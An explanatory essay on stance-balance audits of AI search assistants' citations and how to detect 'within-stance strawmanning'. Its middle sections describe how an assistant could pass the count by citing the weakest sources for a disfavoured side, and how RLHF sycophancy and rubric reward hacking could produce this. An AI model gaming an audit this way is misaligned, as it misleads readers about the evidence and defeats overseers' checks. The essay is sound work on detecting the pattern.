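# Citing weak opposing sources to pass a stance-balance audit, and how to detect it

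## What a stance-balance audit counts and what it misses

AI assistants with web access, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, answer a question by searching for documents, writing a summary and linking to some of what they found. On a disputed question, those links determine which side's evidence a reader can follow up. A stance-balance audit tests whether an assistant's links favour one side. In one form, the stance-mix audit, the auditor asks the assistant disputed questions, labels each cited source by the side it takes, and compares each side's share of the sources with its share in an independent search's results. An assistant that cites five sources for one side and none for the other will usually fail, but one that cites both sides in the expected numbers will pass, even if the sources it picked for one of them are out of date, unreliable or badly argued.

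### How an assistant arrives at its citations

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages between a question and the citations in its answer. The assistant interprets the question and breaks it into narrower searches. For example, if asked whether a congestion charge (a fee for driving into a city centre) harms local shops, it might search separately for sales figures, pedestrian counts and surveys of shopkeepers. It runs those searches on the live web or a stored collection, ranks the results, and passes the most relevant texts to a language model, which writes the answer and places the citations.

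Most documents drop out before the final answer. The six AI search engines that Zhang and colleagues tested cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a first page of results from Google or Bing. The researchers recorded only the links that users see, which are often all an outside auditor can record. From those links, an auditor can tell that a source is missing, but not whether the search failed to find it or the model left it out.

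### Stances, labels and baselines

A source's stance is the side it takes on the question asked. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) grades stance on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting). A document graded 0 may be balanced, unopinionated or irrelevant. A source can take different stances on different questions. For example, a council report might favour a congestion charge on air quality but acknowledge that shops lost trade.

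Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026), in *Bias or Balance?*, counted stances this way in search engine results, and the same steps can be applied to assistants. They took 38 propositions from Wahl-O-Mat, a German website where voters compare their views with those of the parties, and turned each into a search query. Shortly before the 2024 European Parliament election, they collected the top ten results from Google and Bing. Five students judged whether each page agreed with the proposition, disagreed with it or was neutral, and each page received the most common label. This left 724 usable pages. Of Google's pages, 21% agreed, 13% disagreed and 51% were neutral; of Bing's, 36% agreed, 5% disagreed and 46% were neutral. The students' votes were tied on the rest.

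The jurors often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.158, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means unanimity. Part of any gap between an assistant's shares and the expected shares may therefore be labelling noise. Pages that took a side also mostly agreed with the proposition behind the query, and Schultheiß and colleagues suspect that the search engines responded to an attitude implied by the phrasing. An auditor who asks only whether a congestion charge *harms* shops may collect more sources saying that it does than one who asks whether shops do well under it.

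The auditor also has to decide what shares to expect, and there is no neutral answer. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted how often four search engines and two chatbots mentioned each party before the 2024 European and US elections. They compared the results with four possible standards: equal attention for every party, and attention in line with past votes, current polls or press coverage. On questions of fact, equal shares can produce what journalists call false balance, making a debate look more even than the evidence warrants.

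A stance-mix audit takes the expected share of each stance from a retrieval baseline, meaning the sources that an independent search returns for the same question. The auditor doesn't have to set the shares by hand, but any slant in the independent search carries over to the baseline. An older remedy, which Damião and colleagues credit to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, is to pool the results of several search engines.

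### The congestion charge, with numbers

Suppose two assistants are asked whether a congestion charge harms city-centre shops, and each answers with five citations. Stance A is that it does, and stance B is that it does not. The source pool, meaning every relevant source the assistants could have cited, has twelve sources for A and eight for B. Each source has a strength score out of 100 for how well it supports its stance, based on its reliability, currency, directness and quality of argument. All the numbers in this example are invented.

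| | Strength of sources for A | Strength of sources for B |
|---|---|---|
| Source pool | 92, 88, 83, 79, 74, 70, 66, 60, 55, 48, 41, 35 | 90, 84, 78, 70, 61, 52, 40, 31 |
| Cited by the strong-B assistant | 92, 88, 83 | 90, 84 |
| Cited by the weak-B assistant | 92, 88, 83 | 40, 31 |

The auditor's independent search returns the whole pool, so the baseline is 60% A and 40% B. A simple way to measure how far an assistant's citations lie from it is the total variation distance:

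$$TV(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

In this formula, $p_k$ is the share of the assistant's citations that take stance $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of the baseline that does. The result is the fraction of the assistant's citations that would have to change stance for the shares to match. It is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the assistant's citations and the baseline have no stance in common.

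Both assistants cite three sources for A and two for B, so both score a distance of ½(|0.6 − 0.6| + |0.4 − 0.4|) = 0. Replacing one B citation with an A citation would raise the distance to 0.2, and citing only A would raise it to 0.4. The formula works for any number of categories. If ties count as a fourth label, the Google and Bing results that Schultheiß and colleagues collected are about 0.15 apart.

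Total variation ignores order, although people pay more attention to what comes first. Draws and colleagues therefore adapted a family of measures from research on fair rankings. The simplest is the normalised discounted difference:

$$\mathrm{nDD}=\frac{d_1/\log_2 2+d_2/\log_2 3+\dots+d_n/\log_2(n+1)}{Z},\qquad d_i=\left|\frac{a_i}{i}-\frac{a_n}{n}\right|$$

The list has $n$ sources, and $a_i$ of the first $i$ take one chosen stance. For each $i$ from 1 to $n$, the auditor compares that stance's share of the first $i$ sources with its share of the whole list, and $d_i$ is the gap between the two shares. Dividing each gap by $\log_2(i+1)$ gives early gaps more weight, and $Z$ rescales the total so that the most lopsided order scores 1.

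An answer that cites its three A sources before its two B sources scores 0.79. Alternating them, starting with A, lowers the score to 0.47. No order of three and two scores lower, because the first source has to belong to one side. For debates with more than two stances, Draws and colleagues propose a version built on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that never exceeds 1. These measures fit an assistant's answers less well than search results, because the auditor has to treat the order of citations as a search ranking.

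If the two assistants cite in the same order, they also score the same here, because neither formula includes source strength. Yet the strong-B assistant's B sources have an average strength of 87, close to the 88 for its A sources, while the weak-B assistant's B sources average 35.5.

### Straw men and weak men

The weak-B assistant need not have misquoted anyone. In the straw man fallacy, a speaker misstates an opponent's view to refute it more easily. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in 2006 that a speaker can get the same result by choosing which opponent to answer. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) restates their point that answering a relatively weak opponent can misrepresent the strength of the whole opposition. Philosophers now call this a weak man, and *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper, notes that its account of the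 criticised arguments can be scrupulously accurate.

If an assistant wrote that defenders of the charge believe no shop has ever lost a customer to it, anyone who opened the cited page could see that this was a straw man. But suppose the assistant faithfully summarized an unsigned blog post written before the charge began, and left out a careful study of sales before and after it. A fact-checker who compared the summary with the post would find no error, but the reader would still think the case for B was weak.

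Within-stance strawmanning applies the weak man to citations. The assistant cites the right number of sources for a stance but chooses weak ones when stronger ones are available. If the pool had held nothing for B above 40, citing the 40 and the 31 would have been a fair report of a poor case. A is the favoured stance and B the disfavoured stance because the citations help A and harm B, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

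### What published audits of AI search measure

Researchers have measured both the slant and the quality of the sources that AI search engines cite. They have mostly reported the two separately, which leaves open whether one side's sources are worse than the other's.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google between March and May 2025. News outlets received 9% of these citations. Yang scored each outlet's political leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans tended to share its links on Twitter, and took its quality score from a separate compilation of ratings by fact-checkers and similar bodies. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% (OpenAI) and 26.3% (Google) of the news citations, and right-leaning outlets between 0.3% (OpenAI) and 1.2% (Perplexity).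 High-quality outlets received between 89.7% (Perplexity) and 96.2% (OpenAI).

Readers can't tell from those figures how good the right-leaning sources were. At each of the three companies, low-quality citations outnumber right-leaning ones several times over, so the totals could be the same whether every right-leaning source was low-quality or none was. Yang's regressions control for question topic and type, but they don't answer this either, because they treat the left-leaning, right-leaning, high-quality and low-quality percentages as four separate outcomes.

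In the summer of 2025, Zhang and colleagues put a larger set of queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing under controlled conditions. The set had 55,936 queries, including 2,281 controversial questions. They rated the cited domains with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for political leaning and factual reporting. All eight engines leaned left on average. Gemini had the lowest credibility scores, which Zhang and colleagues connect with its narrow sourcing. Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations, and they give it a middling score of −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. They chart credibility and political leaning separately.

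The study closest in design to a stance-mix audit is *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025). For a week in May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the latest news on 24 topics. They compared the outlets in the 504 answers with those returned by Google News, which served as a retrieval baseline. The GPT and Claude models included more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, and the Gemini model included slightly more left-leaning ones. On factual reliability, the GPT model scored higher than Google News, the Claude model slightly lower and the Gemini model about the same.

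The Claude result did not hold when Minici and colleagues rated the outlets by a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain. By that list, all three assistants scored as more reliable than Google News. Minici and colleagues, too, analysed leaning and reliability in separate models.

These audits also rate whole outlets rather than the stance and strength of individual articles, so a careful investigation and a hasty opinion column from the same newspaper get the same score. An outlet's politics is a poor guide to an article's stance on a particular question. A left-leaning paper, for example, may well print the shopkeepers' case against a congestion charge. The answers the audits examined date from 2025, several model generations ago, so the percentages are better evidence of what auditors measure than of how today's assistants behave.

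Yang describes an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o. The AI tool returned more low-quality material than Google News, and the gap was widest for queries about right-wing parties. This is the published result closest to the pattern of citing weak sources for one side, but the audit grouped results by the party in the query, so it does not show whether the sources that supported those parties were weaker than others the tool could have used.

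Users' reactions probably won't catch the weak sources that the audit misses. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which a user preferred one of two answers that both cited news, and found no significant link between the preference and either the leaning or the quality of the outlets. Users did tend to prefer longer answers. Most of the cited outlets were of high quality, so the data may have included too few bad sources to reveal a modest dislike of them. Still, training an assistant on preferences like these will probably do little to discourage weak citations.

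### What developers' own tests grade

AI companies run their own tests of political balance, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics. The two requests in each pair cover the same topic from opposite political sides, and a grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates whether the two replies are equally helpful. The six models tested scored from 66% (Llama 4) to 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), with Anthropic's two at 94% and 95%.

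The grader considers the strength of the evidence in each reply, which the criteria Anthropic released with the test define as reputable statistics, concrete examples, trends and expert testimony. But it looks for these in the text of the reply. The published method doesn't include opening or scoring the cited pages, or searching for better sources that the model passed over. A reply that confidently presented B's 40 and 31, with a statistic from each, could therefore do well.

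Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, still included a section on political bias and even-handedness in 2026. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had shown less political bias in the company's tests than any earlier OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). As Axios describes it, that result compares models but doesn't cover the sources they cite.

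No published study appears to show within-stance strawmanning by a deployed assistant, but no published audit appears to check for it either, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that assistants don't do it. To find a case, an auditor would have to record each cited source's strength and its stance on the question asked, then do the same for the sources with that stance that the assistant left out.

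## Why matching the proportions leaves source quality free

In the congestion charge example, the weak-B assistant matches the baseline exactly while citing the two worst sources for B. Any assistant that helps A as much as it can while passing the audit will do the same, because the audit constrains only how many sources each stance gets.

### The selection problem

Suppose an assistant has to cite $n_A$ sources for A and $n_B$ for B to match the baseline. Within those limits, it picks the sources that give A the largest advantage. If a stance's support is the total strength of its cited sources, the problem is:

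$$\max_{C_A,\,C_B}\;\sum_{i\in C_A}s_i-\sum_{j\in C_B}s_j\qquad\text{subject to}\quad |C_A|=n_A,\;\;|C_B|=n_B$$

Here $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the sets of sources cited for each stance, and $s_i$ is the strength of source $i$. Each stance has its own quota and its own sources, so the assistant can maximize the first sum and minimize the second independently. It does this by citing the $n_A$ strongest sources for A and the $n_B$ weakest for B. If it cited any other source for B, swapping that source for a weaker uncited one would increase A's advantage without changing the counts.

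A pool of twelve sources for A and eight for B gives 220 ways to cite three for A and 28 ways to cite two for B, or 6,160 possible selections. All of them score a distance of 0 in the audit. A's advantage is lowest, at −50, when the assistant cites A's three weakest sources and B's two strongest. It is highest, at 192, in the weak-B assistant's selection, and it is 89 in the strong-B assistant's selection.

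The audit does restrain a slanted assistant. Without it, the assistant could cite A's five strongest sources and none for B, giving A an advantage of 416. The audit requires two sources for B, which cuts the advantage to 192. But if those two had to be B's strongest, it would fall to 89.

Adding up strengths is a crude model of persuasion, but the best five sources are the same under any measure that rises with the strength of each A source and falls with the strength of each B source. The solution could change if sources affect one another. For example, A's two strongest studies might use the same sales data, so that a weaker third study adds more than the second, or the B sources might be so weak that readers stop trusting the whole answer.

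A real assistant can cite a page for B only if the page turns up in its searches and the auditor accepts it as a relevant source for B. Its best strategy is still to cite the weakest admissible B sources. If the auditor rejects anything with a strength below 50, those are the sources with strengths of 52 and 61, and A's advantage falls from 192 to 150.

### Separating stance from strength

Relative entropy gives an exact account of what the count leaves out. It measures how far one distribution departs from another:

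$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The result is in bits, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. Let $P(k,s)$ be the share of an assistant's citations that have stance $k$ and strength $s$, and let $Q(k,s)$ be the same share for the pool. Each joint share is the share of the stance multiplied by the share of that strength within the stance, so $P(k,s)=P(k)\,P(s\mid k)$, and likewise for $Q$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

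$$\log_2\frac{P(k,s)}{Q(k,s)}=\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}+\log_2\frac{P(s\mid k)}{Q(s\mid k)}$$

Averaging both sides over the assistant's citations gives the chain rule for relative entropy:

$$D\big(P(k,s)\,\|\,Q(k,s)\big)=D\big(P(k)\,\|\,Q(k)\big)+\sum_k P(k)\,D\big(P(s\mid k)\,\|\,Q(s\mid k)\big)$$

The left side is the total difference between the citations and the pool in stance and strength. The first term on the right is the difference in stance shares, and the second is the difference in strength within each stance, averaged over the stances. When the baseline has the same shares as the pool, a stance-mix audit tests only whether the first term is 0. The audit uses total variation instead of relative entropy, but each is 0 exactly when the other is. The second term can take any value that the pool allows.

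A source is strong here if it scores 70 or more, middling from 50 to 69, and weak below 50. In the example pool, half the sources for each stance are strong, a quarter are middling and a quarter are weak. Citing only strong sources for a stance gives a divergence of log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, and citing only weak ones gives log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits.

| | Stance shares | Strength within A | Strength within B | Total |
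|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-B assistant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Weak-B assistant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |

The second term is a poor test of slant by itself. The strong-B assistant scores 1 bit because it chose better sources than a random draw would, which is what an assistant should do. An assistant that cited only weak sources for both stances would score 2 bits without favouring either. To detect strawmanning, an auditor also needs to know whether the sources cited for each stance are stronger or weaker than the pool's.

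Grouping the scores into bands also matters. If each exact score were its own category, any three of the twelve A sources would give log₂(12 ÷ 3) = 2 bits, and any two of the eight B sources would also give 2 bits, so the best and worst selections would give the same result.

### Why a check on overall quality doesn't close the gap

An auditor might also check that the cited sources are, on average, at least as strong as the pool. The pool's average strength is 64.85. The weak-B assistant's five sources average (92 + 88 + 83 + 40 + 31) ÷ 5 = 66.8, so it passes both checks.

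It passes because A's strong sources offset B's weak ones. The sources it cites for A are 21.75 points stronger than A's pool average, and those it cites for B are 27.75 points weaker than B's. But A receives 60% of the citations, so the overall average rises by 0.6 × 21.75 − 0.4 × 27.75 = 1.95 points. The larger the favoured stance's share of citations, the more easily its strong sources offset the other stance's weak ones.

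A higher minimum average would rule out this selection, but others would still pass. If the auditor requires an average of 75, the assistant can keep its three A sources and cite the 61 and the 52 for B, for an average of 75.2. Its A sources would average 87.7 and its B sources 56.5. To force the assistant to cite B's two best sources, the auditor would have to set the minimum just below 87.4, the highest average possible with three A sources and two B sources. That is only practical if the auditor already knows the best sources for each stance, and then it would be simpler to check each stance separately.

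### How training could produce the pattern without intent

So far the assistant has been trying to help A. Training could lead to the same selections without anyone, including the developer, intending to help A.

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a developer worried about slant subtracts a penalty for unbalanced citations:

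$$\text{reward}=\text{predicted preference}-\lambda\,TV(p,q)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, but two answers with the same stance shares receive the same penalty whatever the value of $\lambda$. Training therefore favours whichever of the two has the higher predicted preference. If raters like answers that agree with the user, and an answer seems to agree more when the opposing sources are weak, training will favour weak opposing sources.

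Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about such effects. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is wrong.) Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has some property and 0 if it doesn't, let $r$ be the answer's reward, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the optimization. For an idealized form of RLHF, the change in how often the property appears is:

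$$E_{\text{trained}}[g]-E_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{E_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

The base model is the model before this training. If its answers that cite weak sources for the side the user opposes tend to earn more reward, with the highest rewards counting most, then training makes such citations more common. The same is true of any other property an answer can have.

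For example, suppose half of a base model's answers do this and earn 0.2 more reward than the others, rewards are otherwise equal, and $\beta$ is 5. Training multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^{5\times0.2}\approx2.7$, so their share rises from 50% to 73%. If only 1% of answers did this at first, their share would rise to about 2.7%. This small preference therefore has a large effect only if the base model already varies in which sources it cites.

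Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour agreement. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more candidate answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

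The bias they describe favours whatever the user believes, so it can favour different sides of the same topic for different users. If it carries over to citations, a shopkeeper who opposes the congestion charge would get weak sources defending it, and a cyclist who supports it would get weak sources against it. An audit that averaged over both users could find no slant.

Raters' preference for agreeable answers may be too weak to matter much. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in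 Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true.

Stance audits mostly concern contested claims, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues report separately. The gaps for contested factual claims were 9.8, 7.8 and 1.1 points, close to the overall figures, while those for contested moral claims were larger, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3. So whether training would push an assistant towards agreement on disputed questions depends heavily on whose preferences the developer collects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, so better preference data might not remove the whole effect.

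*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training can satisfy a checklist while answers get worse. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then checked the grades. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, that share stayed below 30% and showed no upward trend.

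Even with the strong grader, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that can be met by including something, but its factual correctness, relevance and conciseness fell. "Cites two sources for B" is also such a criterion, and any two B sources satisfy it.

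Adding a criterion for source quality might not be enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up separate criteria, a model can fail an important one and recover the points on easier ones. The overall quality check in the previous subsection has the same flaw.

Applying these findings to citations is conjecture, because the experiments measured what answers say, and an assistant might choose its links differently. For the account to hold, a developer has to reward balanced counts, the base model has to cite weak opposing sources at least some of the time, and raters have to prefer the answers that result. The last condition is the most doubtful. Yang found no significant association between users' preferences and the quality of the news outlets cited, and raters who don't open the links may never learn how good the sources are. They could still respond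 to the text, because a weak source usually gives the assistant less to say for B.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a stand-in for the true goal hackable if it can rank one policy above another when the true goal ranks them the other way round. The stance count meets this definition. An assistant that cited the A sources scored 92 and 88 and the B sources scored 90, 84 and 78 would have a distance of 0.2, so it would do worse in the audit than the weak-B assistant, although most readers would learn more from it.

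Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result for their model, which is that if optimization of an incomplete measure settles on a final state, everything the measure omits ends up at its minimum. The result relies on the assumption that giving up some of an omitted quality always makes room for more of a measured one. Citations need not work this way, since a link to a careful study takes up no more space than a link to a poor blog post. If the count were the whole reward, an assistant would have no reason to prefer either. Something else would have to lower the strength of B's sources. Raters' liking for agreement could do this, and so could the effort of searching, if B's best studies were behind paywalls or took extra searches to find.

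### The same objection in fairness theory

Researchers who study fairness in decisions about people encountered this problem more than a decade ago. One common standard, statistical parity, requires a decision-maker to select members of different groups at the same rate. A stance-mix audit applies this standard to sources. Both example assistants cite three of the twelve A sources and two of the eight B sources, so each assistant selects 25% of the sources for each stance.

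*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) argues that statistical parity can hold while individuals receive blatantly unfair treatment. A decision-maker could deliberately select unqualified members of a group, then use their poor results to justify discriminating against the group later. In the paper's example, auditors of some firms reportedly check that enough minority candidates get job interviews, but pay less attention to whether the firms invite the best ones.

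Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, restate the objection that matching percentages still allows a system to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. They add that this can happen naturally when the system has little or no training data about one group. Dwork and colleagues likewise note that a decision-maker without malice might choose at random from a group instead of looking for its qualified members. According to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), statistical parity is particularly easy to game.

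The analogy holds for both the arithmetic and the possible causes. Over many answers, an assistant that ranks A's sources well but picks B's at random would cite A sources averaging 87.7 and B sources averaging 63.25. This could happen if, for example, most of the research supporting B were in a language the assistant's search tool handles badly. The self-fulfilling part of the objection also applies, since readers who keep seeing poor sources for B may conclude that B has no good ones.

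The analogy fails because the people wronged are the readers, not the sources. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, gives six accounts of why discrimination is wrong, including that it relies on irrelevant traits, demeans people, penalizes them for things they can't control and compounds past injustice. None of these applies to a blog post or a study. Readers have a claim to fair treatment because they rely on the assistant for an accurate picture of the evidence.

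An auditor needn't object when an assistant always cites the same excellent source for B. This does readers no harm, and a good study, unlike a qualified job applicant, isn't wronged by being passed over every time. Fairness to a group can also justify making allowances for past disadvantage, but an auditor shouldn't ask for such allowances when judging sources. If B has few good studies because nobody would fund them, that may be unjust to its researchers, but presenting the studies as stronger than they are would mislead readers.

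Hardt and colleagues' alternative to statistical parity compares how qualified members of each group fare, using outcome data such as whether past borrowers repaid their loans. An auditor of sources has no equivalent data, because no later event reveals whether a source was strong, so the auditor has to judge its strength directly.

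## Listing the available sources and scoring their strength

To tell whether an assistant chose weak sources for B, an auditor needs a list of the B sources it could have chosen and a strength score for each. The auditor should finish both before looking at what the assistant cited. Otherwise, the auditor may search hardest for sources that would make the assistant look bad, or score a page lower because the assistant used it.

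### Building the source pool

The auditor first sets the exact question and a cut-off date. The date should be the day the assistant answered, because the assistant couldn't have cited a study published later. Web pages change, so the auditor also saves a copy of each one.

Next, the auditor runs the question through several search systems, using some wordings that lean towards each side. The systems should use different indexes. Some smaller search engines buy their results from Google or Bing, so searching three of them may amount to one search. For the congestion charge, a reasonable set would be Google, Bing, an index of academic papers and the websites of councils that have tried a charge.

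People and programs that search differently find different sources. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) shows this for Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users attach short, sourced corrections to posts and other users rate them. The study compared 1,614 notes that its AI writer produced from November 2025 to January 2026 with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. The human notes cited X itself far more often (18.7%, against 4.2% for the AI notes), while the AI notes cited Reuters more often (7.7% against 1.6%). A pool of sources that reflected only one group's habits would have missed much of what the other group used.

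When removing duplicates, the auditor should count an agency story once, even if twenty newspapers carry it, but should not merge a news report with the study it describes. An assistant could make B look weak by citing a three-sentence news item for B and full studies for A, and an auditor who had merged the news item with its study would miss this. The auditor should keep both in the pool and record that the news item depends on the study.

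Searches will still miss some sources, so the auditor asks informed advocates of each side to nominate their best ones. A retailers' association could nominate sources for A, and a transport charity could nominate sources for B. Each side can nominate the same number, perhaps five, and does so before seeing the assistant's answers. The auditor can also ask each side to name the best sources for the opposing side. If both name the same study for B, neither can easily dismiss it later.

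Nominating a source adds it to the pool but does not affect its score. Advocates could still distort the pool. For example, an advocate of A could add many weak sources for B, which would make whatever the assistant cited for B look strong by comparison. The limit on nominations reduces this risk. The auditor also records whether each source came from a search, a nomination or both, and can then repeat the analysis without the sources found only through nominations.

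One side may refuse to nominate sources. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, considered a similar problem when it told radio stations to air opposing views, because a group could have blocked discussion of a subject by staying away. In *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees* (1949), the FCC answered that a station might need only to make a reasonable effort to find a spokesman and keep the offer open. An auditor can do the same, and should report that one side's nominations are missing.

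### How deep to search

A pool that is too shallow leaves out strong sources. If the auditor reads only the first page of results and finds just three of the example pool's eight B sources, with strengths of 52, 40 and 31, B's average strength appears to be 41. The weak-B assistant, which cites the 40 and the 31, then falls only 5.5 points short of the average instead of 27.75.

A very deep pool causes the opposite problem. Suppose the auditor adds 32 forum posts and abandoned web pages, all weaker than the source scoring 31. In the original pool, that source was stronger than none of the seven other B sources, and the source scoring 40 was stronger than one. Now they are stronger than 82% and 85% of the others, so even the weak-B assistant seems to have chosen carefully. Deep searching can also turn up an excellent thesis that no ordinary search would find, which makes every assistant seem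 to have passed over the best source.

The auditor should therefore set the depth in advance, for example at the top 30 results from each system and wording, and exclude pages that don't address the question. Repeating the analysis with only the top ten results shows how much the outcome depends on depth. If an assistant passes at one depth and fails at the other, the result may reflect the pool of sources more than the assistant's behavior.

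The overlap between searches and nominations gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the searches find $n_1$ sources for a stance, the advocates nominate $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If searches find six B sources and advocates name four, with three on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 4 ÷ 3 = 8. The lists contain seven different sources, so about one is missing. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a source more likely to appear on the other. Well-known studies tend to appear on both, so the true number missing is probably higher.

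### Five dimensions of strength

No single instrument measures strength, so the auditor scores each source from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. These anchors suit a question of fact:

| Dimension | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the outlet | Often publishes falsehoods | Mixed record | Accurate, and corrects its errors |
| Currency | Events have overtaken it | Partly out of date | Nothing relevant has changed since |
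| Directness | Answers a different question | Covers a similar place or outcome | Answers the question asked |
| Type of evidence | Assertion or anecdote | Survey, or a simple before-and-after count | Comparison that rules out other explanations |
| Quality of argument | Conclusion doesn't follow | Follows, but ignores obvious objections | Follows, and answers the best objections |

Auditors usually judge a source's reliability by looking up its outlet in a rating service such as Media Bias/Fact Check. The grade covers the whole outlet, so a carelessly reported article in a reliable newspaper gets too high a score. A new or specialist outlet may have no grade.

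To score how current each source is, the auditor should list the events that matter to the question and count how many the source predates. A common mistake is to reward newness for its own sake. A study of shop sales in the charge's first year may still be the best evidence a decade later, whereas last month's article is already out of date if the council has since doubled the fee. Most pages carry a date, but some websites change it whenever they update the page, so an archived copy is a safer guide.

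To score directness, a trained reader compares the source with the exact wording of the question. Readers tend to score a source too highly when it only shares the question's topic. A report on the national decline of high streets may mention congestion charges several times without addressing their effect on sales.

Checklists for the type of evidence often come from medicine, where reviewers use a system called GRADE to sort bodies of evidence into four levels of certainty. Randomised trials start at the highest level and observational studies lower down, and reviewers then adjust for flaws and strengths. Auditors who borrow the ranking but skip the adjustments will overrate a badly run comparison of eight shops and underrate a careful survey of 800. Some disputes, such as whether it is fair to charge drivers at all, depend on values instead of data. For those, the auditor should drop the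 evidence-type dimension and average the other four.

Human raters or language models score the quality of an argument using a written guide. This score is the most vulnerable to the rater's own opinions, because people tend to find an argument more convincing when they already accept its conclusion. A good guide therefore breaks the judgement into narrower questions, such as whether the source states its evidence, whether its conclusion goes beyond that evidence, and whether the source addresses an objection that the other side actually makes.

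Here is how the scores might work out for the B source with a strength of 40. Suppose it is an opinion column in a respected national newspaper, published two years before the charge began. Three raters scored the last three dimensions:

| Dimension | What the auditor or raters found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the outlet | The rating service gives the newspaper its top grade | 4 |
| Currency | The column predicts the effects of a charge that has since begun | 1 |
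| Directness | It is mostly about a pedestrianised street in another city (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Type of evidence | It quotes one café owner and a small poll (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Quality of argument | It assumes that lost drivers will return on foot (0, 1, 2) | 1 |

The total is 8 out of 20, or 40 out of 100. An auditor who used only the outlet's grade would have given the column full marks.

Adding the scores treats the dimensions as equally important and lets a good outlet make up for a bad argument. Doubling the weight on reliability would raise the column to 50. Multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root, which penalises sources with uneven scores, would lower it to 33. There is no correct formula, so the auditor should choose one in advance, publish the scores for each dimension and check whether the verdict on the assistant changes under other reasonable formulas.

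### What outlet ratings leave out

Applying outlet ratings to thousands of links takes little effort, but many links have no rating. Li and Bakker looked up every link in their notes in Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered 57.9% of the 2,436 links in the AI notes and 38.4% of the 1,637 links in the human notes. When they used an aggregate of six expert rating sets, including Media Bias/Fact Check, coverage rose only to 60.2% and 42.0%.

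Unrated links can change the result of a comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the rated links averaged 3.48 in the AI notes and 3.21 in the human notes. Depending on how the unrated links would score, the average for all links could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.1 for the AI notes and from 1.2 to 4.3 for the human notes. The true averages are unlikely to be at those extremes, but we can't tell from the ratings alone which group cited better sources.

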